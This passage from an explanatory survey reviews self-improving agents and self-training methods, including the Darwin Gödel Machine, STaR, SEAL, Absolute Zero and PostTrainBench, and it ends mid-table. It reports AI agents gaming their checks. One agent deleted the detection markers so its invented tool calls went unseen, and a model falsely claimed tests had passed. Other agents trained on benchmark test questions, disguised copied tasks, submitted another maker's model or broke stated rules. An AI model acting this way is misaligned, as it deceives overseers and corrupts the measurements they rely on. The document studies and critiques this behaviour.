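Some agents can edit the code of their harness to change their tools and working habits, which a skill file leaves as they are. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this repeatedly. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Since nobody can prove this in practice, the system tests each change on programming tasks instead.

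The system begins with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, it selects an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one improvement and programs it into a copy of its own code. The copy then attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, which only about half of the new agents could. Agents that score lower than their parents are kept too, because a change that does harm at first may become useful when combined with a later one.

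The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the collection of faults in existing programs, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14% to 38%. Among other things, the agents had learned to replace a specific piece of text without overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

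Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system without some of its parts:

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Only the latest agent can make changes | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent can make changes | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive clearly matters, because the system made almost no progress when it could only build on its latest agent. In the third row, the first agent programmed all the improvements and never got better at doing so, yet the system still achieved about 60% of the full gain. Most of the progress therefore came from trying many changes and keeping the useful ones. The remaining 40% may come from agents getting better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot,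 with similar results, but they give only one figure for each reduced version.

The Polyglot gain is also smaller on the full benchmark, where the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks and the first agent solved 14.2%. The 38% came from the 50 tasks the system had used to select that best agent, and some of its lead there was luck.

To find out whether the improvements helped on only one benchmark, the researchers tested agents developed on one benchmark on the other. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as much as the first agent. The agent developed on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%. The improved harness also worked with other models, but unevenly. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the harness developed there added only about one point for each of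 two Claude models.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues describe the fees for using the models as significant. An agent can also build tools more directly. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which adds to its own set of tools while working on a task.

### An agent that tampered with its own test

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the context got very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result without calling the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, though it hadn't run any.

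To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the harness put special markers in its log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained one of these markers, the model had invented the call. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding invented calls and using real tools. The researchers hid the scoring code from the agents because they had found that agents exploited the scoring more often when they could see it.

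After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 out of 2 points through real improvements, such as removing invented results from its output. Another had reached the full 2 points after two changes. It had disobeyed its instructions by deleting the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, so the fault remained but was no longer detected.

The researchers noticed because they read the code. If they had looked only at the score, they would have picked the agent that had disabled the measurement. An agent that rewrites its harness therefore needs a check it can't alter, and someone has to decide which parts of the program the agent can change and which parts make up the check.

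### Changing the way an agent improves itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing one's own code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. An agent that reviews scientific papers doesn't get this benefit, because judging papers better won't help it edit its code.

Hyperagents, a 2026 system developed partly at Meta, puts two agents into one program. One does the task and the other rewrites the program, including its own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups Hyperagents with Gödel Agent, an earlier system that could also edit its own method of self-modification, and credits both with gains in more than one field.

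Hyperagents applied its method to programming, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematical proofs. The agents changed how they improved themselves, for example by adding a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed. Some of these changes also helped when the agents moved to a different kind of task.

Liu and van der Schaar had called the lack of such changes the largest gap in current systems. Hyperagents narrows the gap by letting the agent revise how it looks for improvements, but doesn't close it, because people still chose the tasks and the scoring method.

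### What has become of the benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a reliable measure of programming ability, and Epoch AI now rates it as flawed. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

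Faulty tests lower the scores of the old and new agents alike, so they don't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. Leaked solutions are more of a concern, because a better editing tool could also help a model reproduce a fix it remembers. Zhang and colleagues chose Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it, which offers some protection.

In the TRACE experiments, the newer model Qwen3.6-27B solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified before any special training, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 50%. The settings differ, but a better model can evidently make up for a lot of work on the harness. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may be true of current programming benchmarks, but expect more complex work to keep requiring things a model can't contain, such as external memory.

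### New abilities and better use of old ones

An agent that writes itself a file converter can read files it could not read before, although its underlying model could already program. Whether the agent has gained an ability or only used an existing one better depends on what it could have done without the converter. One way to find out is to give the same agent many attempts without it. If the agent sometimes succeeds, the converter makes it more reliable, but if it never does, the converter has let it do something new.

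By this standard, much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain looks like better use of existing abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three times as many problems with a better harness, so the simple one had been limiting it. Making several attempts and choosing between them would also raise the score of an agent that had learned nothing, and none of the reduced versions gave the first agent the same number of attempts to control for this. SkillAny saves procedures only from tasks it believes it has solved, so each program repeats something the agent has apparently done before.

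Small programs can still combine to do something new. Voyager built its later functions on earlier ones, and its progress levelled off without its library of saved functions. GPT-4 could do each step, but without the library the agent would have had to work out a long sequence from scratch every time.

How far an agent gets with code and instructions depends on what it lacks:

| What the agent lacks | Can it close the gap by writing? |
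|---|---|
| A tool for exact, repeatable work, such as converting files | Yes, if the model can program the tool and check the results |
| A good routine for something it can already do | Often, once it has seen its own attempts fail or succeed |
| Knowledge, such as the standard method for estimating flood risk | Only if it can look the knowledge up or infer it from feedback |
| Fluency or a trained eye | Partly, because rules cover only what words can describe |

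SkillsBench mostly tests gaps in knowledge. Without files, no model completed a task about the reports that US investment funds must submit. With a curated file that explained where to find the reports and how to read them, agents succeeded in 68.5% of attempts. An agent without that knowledge couldn't have written the file by reasoning alone, but it might have if it could search the web and test what it found.

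Screenwriting shows that written rules can improve some parts of a craft, at least those that involve deliberate choices, such as how to end a scene. Fluency in a language is harder to acquire this way, because the clinic's model would have to apply hundreds of rules to every sentence and would still lack the idioms nobody had written down.

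## Can a model generate its own training data and learn from it?

Training a model to be fluent in a rare language takes examples, but few exist. A model could write its own, but they would contain its gaps and errors. Whether training on them helps depends largely on how they are processed first.

### Attempt, check, train, repeat

Usually, a model attempts many problems, a verifier checks the attempts, and the model trains on the ones that pass. It then attempts the problems again, solves a few more, and trains on the new solutions. The model could already write each solution at least occasionally before training on it, and the verifier adds information about which solutions to imitate.

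In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this loop to step-by-step reasoning. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, ten worked examples and 9,741 everyday multiple-choice questions with an answer key. One question was where you put your grapes just before checking out. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to right answers, had the new model try the questions again, and repeated this until scores levelled off.

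The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because a failed problem produces no training example. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning as if it had found the answer without the hint.

| Method | Everyday questions | School maths |
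|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with a few worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The model in the second row is the fairest baseline because it had the same answer key. The 12.5-point gain on the everyday questions therefore came from training on self-written reasoning. The gain brought GPT-J almost level with a version of GPT-3 about 30 times its size, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. In a separate addition experiment, GPT-J's success rate on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% after one round with hints.

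The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't start improving this way even in arithmetic. The method also needs a verifier that lucky guesses rarely pass. With five options per question, a guess is right one time in five, and checking it against the answer key doesn't distinguish it from sound reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's attempts more varied to collect more correct answers, they got worse models, because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

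The loop can also make a model worse at noticing what it lacks, the first of the six steps. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as a method that prioritizes accuracy and often makes calibration much worse. A likely reason is that the model trains only on successful attempts, so its training data contains no examples of justified doubt.

### A model that writes its own study notes

In STaR, the model writes solutions and people decide how to train on them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, handed over part of that decision. Their system, SEAL, has a model write a self-edit, which is training text, training settings or both. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy. In the basic version,

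reward = 1 if the updated copy does better on the test, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then fine-tune the model on the rewarded self-edits, so that it generates more like those. STaR uses the same loop, but with solutions instead of study notes.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to absorb short passages and answer questions about them without seeing them again. It wrote five sets of notes per passage, each a list of things that follow from the text, and the researchers kept the set that helped most. After two rounds of this training, they tested the model on new passages with 974 questions:

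| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% |

Training on the bare passage hardly helped, so the notes matter a great deal. The lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, amounts to about seven questions and could be due to chance. The 7-point gain from SEAL training is more convincing, but the researchers got a larger gain without SEAL training by rewording their request. The model scored 49.3% when they asked for a "long list" of implications and 49.4% when they asked it to rewrite the passage in several ways. SEAL training still improved the scores for all five prompts they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, and brought the rewriting prompt to 55.6%. The model had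 learned to write better notes of the kind a person requested, but it hadn't discovered which kind to write.

The second experiment used visual puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. In each self-edit, the model chose which variations of the examples to train on (such as rotated or resized copies), how fast to learn, how many times to go through the material, and whether to learn from the whole text or only the answers. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, practised writing self-edits on 11 puzzles and then wrote five for each of 8 new ones. Of these, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before SEAL training. The success rate was 0% when the model saw the examples in its context but didn't train on them.

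The model succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts, on eight puzzles that the researchers had picked because it could solve them with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, it solved all eight. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose workable training settings, but it provides little evidence about puzzles for which nobody knows whether such settings exist.

SEAL also requires a lot of computation. Scoring one self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round with 50 passages took 750 such runs and about six hours on two high-end chips. That is manageable for a model with 7 billion weights, but a leading model would need far more computation.

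Zweiger and colleagues also had the model learn a series of passages in sequence, and its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. Its performance didn't collapse, but the method did nothing to protect old knowledge. According to VentureBeat's *Self improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, a later version of the paper found that larger models write more useful self-edits, but Pari said the team had not tested whether the ability transfers to entirely new domains. Zweiger told MIT News, in *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, that fully deployed models of this kind "are still far off".

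### Problems that a model sets itself

STaR and SEAL need people to supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets and solves them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then gets two of these three pieces and has to work out the third, by predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing the program from examples. The computer rejects any program that doesn't run, is unsafe or gives different results when rerun. It can also check every solution, so people don't have to write the answers.

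If the model earned points for setting problems it could solve, it would set easy ones. If it earned points for defeating itself, it would set impossible ones. Absolute Zero therefore has the model attempt each new problem several times and calculates the share of successes, *s*. The reward for setting the problem is

1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1.

*R-Zero*, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published later in 2025, starts with two copies of a model. A Challenger writes maths questions and a Solver answers each one several times. No computer can check the answers, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If *a* is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the Challenger's main reward is

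1 − 2 · |*a* − ½|.

The Challenger also loses points for questions that resemble each other.

Suppose the model solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts. In Absolute Zero, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In R-Zero, if those two attempts share the most common answer, it is 1 − 2 · |0.25 − 0.5| = 0.5. The rewards for other results are:

| Successful attempts (for R-Zero, attempts with the most common answer) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
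|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas favour problems at the edge of the model's ability. R-Zero's reward is highest for problems on which the Solver's answers are evenly split, and Absolute Zero's is highest for problems the model almost never solves. As the model improves, its old problems become easy and stop earning rewards, so it has to set harder ones.

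Absolute Zero trained a 7-billion-weight coding model only on programming problems the model set itself, and its score on maths tests rose by about 15 points. R-Zero raised the average maths score of a 4-billion-weight model by about 6 points. But training the models to set better problems may explain only a little of these gains. When Absolute Zero trained only the model's problem-solving, the overall score was just 1.4 points lower than with full training.

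In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one copy of a model writes questions that take several searches to answer, and another copy learns to find the answers with a search engine. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a judge as well as a challenger that sets tasks and a solver that attempts them.

### What the difficulty reward misses

Absolute Zero's reward for difficult problems leads the model to skills it is weak in, but not to skills it lacks entirely. A problem with no successes in eight attempts earns nothing, the same as a problem solved every time. This is reasonable, because an unsolved problem may be impossible, and the model can't learn from attempts that all fail. In SkillMentor, a stronger model showed that a task was possible, but a model working alone has no such proof.

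Eight attempts is also a small sample. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts about two thirds of the time (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66), so the system will usually discard a problem the model could have learned from.

R-Zero also misses errors that the Solver makes consistently. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, it treats the question as mastered. A question that triggers such an error therefore earns no reward, while an ambiguous question that splits the Solver's answers may earn a high one. The method would likewise miss a mistake that the clinic's translation model made every time.

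Neither reward measures whether a skill is useful or what the difficult problems have in common. Unlike TRACE, these loops move from one hard problem to the next without identifying a skill. They may still teach the model a skill it lacks, but only if it happens to generate problems that require that skill.

### What the model chose and what people fixed

| System | The model chose | The researchers fixed |
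|---|---|---|
| STaR | The reasoning for each answer | The questions, the answer key and the training method |
| SEAL, passages | The content of its notes | The passages, the type of notes, the test questions and the training settings |
| SEAL, puzzles | Variations of the examples and several training settings | The puzzles, the menu of options and the correct answers |
| Absolute Zero | The programs, the inputs and the solutions | The three types of problem, the difficulty reward and the use of a computer as verifier |
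| R-Zero | The questions and, by majority vote, the answers | The subject, the difficulty reward and the voting rule |

The model's share grows over the years, but in every case people started the process and decided how to train. Even a self-edit could in principle include much more. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that it could be any program, including one that collects new data or improves the harness, while SEAL limited it to a fixed template and a fixed way of updating the weights. (Agents that choose the training method themselves need a different kind of test, in which they run the whole job.)

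The systems differ most in how they verify answers. Python can correctly mark any number of programming problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the accuracy of the voters. Measured against a stronger model's answers, the accuracy of the answers R-Zero trained on fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, because the questions had become harder.

### When a model marks its own work

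A model that marks its own answers can still improve if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. This is plausible for many tasks. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. Researchers call the difference between these two abilities the generation–verification gap. Yuda Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2025), measure it as the gain in accuracy when a model keeps only the answers it approves of.

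Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. It approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which leaves 32 right and 18 wrong answers. The approved answers are therefore 64% right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%, and a model that learned to imitate them perfectly would improve from 40% to 64%. If it approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and training would teach it nothing about correctness. If it approved wrong answers at a higher rate, training would make it worse.

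Repeating the loop also helps less each time. The 18 wrong answers are the ones the model failed to recognise as wrong, so if it judges them the same way next time, another round removes none of them. Song and colleagues found that self-improvement typically levelled off after a few rounds, while the model's answers became less varied. They also found that models were hardly any better at judging answers to factual questions than at producing them, because a model that doesn't know an answer can't recognise it either.

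This limit assumes that no information comes in from outside and that the model's judgement doesn't improve. The first assumption fails when the model can use a compiler, a search engine or a customer's reply. Zweiger and colleagues similarly say that methods in which a model rewards itself are limited by its current ability to evaluate, and that learning from external data is more promising. But their own method, SEAL, depended on test questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. This might work for facts stated in a passage, because the model can check its answers against the text, but a model learning a rare language has no such text.

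### Training on unchecked output

A model trained repeatedly on its own unchecked text can lose what it learned. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. The results got worse with each generation. A prompt about medieval architecture eventually produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this decline model collapse.

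When a model trains on its own text, rare expressions disappear first. If an expression occurs in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences will lack it about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A model that only copies the frequencies in that sample will never use the expression, and neither will models trained on its output. Training on self-written text is therefore especially risky for a language with little original text, where many words and idioms are rare from the start.

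The worst results assume that each generation trains only on the output of the one before it, with nothing filtered out and no original text kept. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed one of these assumptions in a 2024 paper. In a simple statistical model (linear regression with random noise), they compared replacing the old data in every generation with adding the new data to it. With replacement, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original error. With accumulation, it never exceeds

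1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times the original error.

After ten generations, the error would have grown tenfold in one case and by at most 64% in the other. Language models are far more complicated than linear regression, but the team found the same pattern in experiments with small ones.

Model collapse doesn't rule out all self-training. STaR discards wrong answers and restarts from the original model in every round, and Absolute Zero checks its problems by running them. These precautions remove most errors but don't prevent the loss of variety. A verifier passes more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones, and more solutions by a familiar method than by an unusual one, so the training data can become less varied even if everything in it is correct.

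### A learner that changes what it can learn

An agent that can redesign itself faces another statistical problem. Each change may look like an improvement on the available tests, while the agent becomes so flexible that good test results no longer mean much. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) proves when this happens.

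The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of rules as the largest number of examples the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. For example, when the sign of a polynomial labels points on a line plus or minus, polynomials of degree 1 can separate 2 points in every way, and polynomials of degree *d* can do so for *d* + 1 points. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing examples, so an agent that raises it whenever the fit improves can end up with a curve that matches all its examples but predicts new ones badly.

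Wang and colleagues consider all the rules that an agent could reach by changing itself. They prove that some fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee a rule close to the best one available, whatever the data look like, if and only if this whole set of rules has a finite VC dimension.

They also propose a rule with two gates. The agent may adopt a change only if

1. its error on separate validation examples falls by more than a set margin, and
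2. the new version stays within a family of rules whose VC dimension *K* someone has capped in advance.

The margin is 2*ε* + *τ*. The term *ε* allows for chance and grows roughly with √(*K*/*n*), where *K* measures the agent's flexibility and *n* is the number of validation examples, so an agent that is twice as flexible needs about twice as many examples for the same protection. The term *τ* is the real improvement that each change must bring. With high probability, this requirement limits how many changes the agent can make. For example, if its error is 30%, the best possible error is 10% and *τ* is 2 points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

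The proof assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, that validation examples are separate from training examples, that the agent finds the best-fitting rule in each family, and that it changes one aspect of itself at a time. Real self-training breaks several of these conditions. In Absolute Zero, the problems change as the model improves. The theorem also concerns the worst possible data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often works much better than such results would predict.

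It also doesn't rule out the loops above. STaR and SEAL change the numbers in a network of fixed size, and a computer stores those numbers with limited precision, so the network can represent only finitely many rules. Its VC dimension is therefore finite, although far too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. The warning applies more to agents that keep adding tools, memory and components. Wang and colleagues add that such agents must not be able to rewrite the gate, a danger familiar from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

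### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If a model trains only on solutions it could already produce, it may never learn anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, using a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and the attempts are independent,

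pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 96% |
| After training | 40% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning makes a model much better at solving problems in one attempt, but the trained model can solve fewer problems overall. Yue and colleagues found that in maths, programming and visual reasoning, trained models solved more problems than the original models when both had one or a few attempts at each. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and often overtook them. The original models also already assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions. A model trained instead on a stronger model's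 solutions learned to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable without extending the range of problems they can solve.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by luck. Answers in AIME, a US maths contest that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer, and found that the trained model kept its lead on AIME even with many attempts. This weakens the maths evidence but doesn't refute it, because Yue and colleagues had read some of the original models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. They also saw the pattern in programming, where random guesses rarely pass the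 tests.

Others replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of task that the original failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weak. On some maths tests, the trained model did little or no better than the original when both were given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

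The cleanest evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, because researchers can control what the model already knows. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. Afterwards, the model could combine operations it had never seen together and apply more than two in a row. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems, which is close to what STaR does, didn't have this effect. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025), who also used artificial tasks, found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve only if earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of its ability. This supports the idea behind the difficulty rewards, although the researchers, rather than the model, chose the problems.

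*SkillFactory*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, describes a way to teach a model habits it doesn't show at all, such as checking an answer or going back to try another method. The researchers rearranged the model's own attempts into examples of these habits and fine-tuned the model on them before reinforcement learning. At first the model did worse, but after reinforcement learning it used the habits and did better on harder versions of the task than a model without this preparation. No stronger model supplied the examples. But people decided which habits were missing and what they should look like, so the model didn't have to identify what it lacked.

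These results are compatible if "new" can mean a new combination. Reinforcement learning often only makes a model choose its better solutions more frequently, but with suitable problems it can also teach the model to combine known parts in ways it couldn't before. None of the experiments shows a model acquiring a part that was missing from both its earlier training and its environment.

The distinction matters less for self-teaching than the dispute suggests. Most users would say that a model lacks a skill if it solves the relevant problems only 2% of the time. Training that raises the rate to 80% removes that deficit, even if a researcher could have found a correct solution among the original model's attempts. The distinction matters when the success rate is effectively zero. A model that knows the words and grammar of a rare language could learn to combine them better by practising with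 a good verifier. But if it has never encountered the local expression for a migraine, it won't learn it from practice alone and has to find a text or a speaker that provides it.

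## Can an agent plan and run a whole training job?

In self-training loops such as SEAL, people had largely decided how the model would train. Starting with only a named weakness leaves more to decide: which data to use, which training method, how much time to spend on each attempt, and when to stop. The right plan depends on the weakness. A model that gives correct answers in the wrong format may need only a few thousand examples, while a model that can't do contest mathematics needs a different method and probably much more training.

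Planning is hard to test by itself, because a low score can come from a bad plan or from a bug in the code that carries out a good one. Researchers have mostly given agents whole training jobs, then read the logs or removed parts of the harness to see what affected the score.

### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model (one without post-training), a benchmark, internet access and ten hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. It supplied no training code, data or settings. The agent had to improve the model's benchmark score as much as possible. There were 28 jobs, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with seven benchmarks. The agents could run the benchmark at any time to check their progress, but the rules forbade them to train on its questions, alter the scoring or submit a model that someone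 else had post-trained.

The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The table shows average scores across the four base models:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with worked examples in the context | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Makers' own post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
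| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| School maths | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Each benchmark's weight in the average is proportional to

1 / (makers' score − untrained score),

so benchmarks on which the makers gained least count most. A point in contest maths counts about three times as much as a point in function calling.

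Opus 4.6's training tripled the base models' average score, but much of that gain came from getting them to answer in the required format. The untrained models often failed because they didn't use it, and a few worked examples in the context raised their average to 18.1% without training. Opus 4.6's training scored 5.1 points higher than that, but the whole difference came from function calling, and on the other six benchmarks combined, training did no better than the examples.

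In function calling, agents sometimes train a model to a higher score than its developers did. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. Another small model, SmolLM3-3B, reached 91% with an agent's training, compared with 84% for its developers' version. The developers use far more computing power, but they want a model that can do many things, while the agent had to prepare it for only one test.

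The 89% also comes from an agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, that trained on this benchmark's test questions with three of the four base models. The questions are available online in a section labelled "train". Rank and colleagues gave runs that did this the untrained model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed their check. But they used a language model to check, and they acknowledge that it can miss cases.

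### How the agents spent their time

The log of one job shows both weak planning and a good recovery. Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It confirmed that the model solved none of 20 sample tasks, found a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove those that overlapped with the benchmark. It then started a run with 203,178 examples. A time limit ended the run after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The full run would have taken nearly 15 hours, but the whole job was limited to ten. The agent could have worked this out early from the progress display.

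With just under four hours left, the agent cut the material to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 29% of the tasks. A last run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost less than $5 in Opus 4.5 fees.

Most agents stopped well before their time was up. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours. Agents that worked longer in the same harness tended to score higher, but not all of them seemed to benefit from more time. Opus 4.5 made little progress after five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the tenth. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, the agents often stopped before using ten.

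The agents also varied their methods very little, and all of them relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its jobs. Some agents wrote up to ten versions of their training script, but they mostly changed the data and settings, not the method. Fine-tuning is a reasonable choice for a short job, but the agents seldom found out whether another method would have worked better.

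### Training on the exam

Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of training on test material across five of the agents they added later. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6 copied programming tasks from the benchmark and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copies harder to spot. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 handed in the makers' own post-trained model.

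In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it must not use OpenAI's models to write training data. Four and a half hours later, after several failures, it used them for that anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in its context by then.

Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

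One of the violations looks a lot like good self-teaching. Opus 4.6 checked which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples for those kinds of failure. This would be a good way to learn from practice questions, but these questions were also the final test. Even agents that followed the rules could choose their best version by its score on the benchmark used for their final result, so the scores probably overstate the skill somewhat.

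### Scores of newer agents

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists results from the public PostTrainBench records, including 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol closed about two thirds of the gap between the untrained models and the makers' versions, up from about a third for Opus 4.6.

This improvement goes beyond the format of the answers. The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the untrained models given worked examples on all seven benchmarks, including programming (64% compared with 32%) and school maths (69% compared with 45%). They still scored far below the makers' versions in creative writing (26% compared with 70%) and contest maths (8% compared with 29%).

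### Guidance written by people

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, asked whether agents would do better with the working habits of experienced engineers. They wrote guidance and scripts for four parts of the job:

- Data: inspect the benchmark's format, then select, build and check the training examples.
- Training: use one standard software package and try a small run before a large one.
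- Evaluation: run the real benchmark, look at 15 random answers and classify each main type of failure as a problem with the data, the training or the answer format.
- Logging and planning: record every attempt, then state the next goal, the change to make and what would count as success.

With this guidance, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9% in OpenAI's Codex harness and from 19.7% to 23.4% in another harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker agent, improved from 12.1% to 19.6%. Any one of these gains could be partly due to chance. Rank and colleagues had measured 20.2% for GPT-5.4 in Codex without guidance, though on a different chip. That is 3 points below the 23.2% measured here for nearly the same setup, and the guidance added only slightly more than that. But the average score rose in all three setups, so chance is a less likely explanation.

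Yu and colleagues then removed one part of the guidance at a time and had GPT-5.4 train one of the base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Guidance | Score | Trained versions the agent evaluated | Improvements it kept | Evaluation commands that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 32.6% | 111 | 7 | 7.6% |
| No data guidance | 29.1% | 95 | 4 | 7.0% |
| No evaluation guidance | 24.0% | 70 | 4 | 22.8% |
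| No logging and planning guidance | 24.1% | 30 | 2 | 19.6% |
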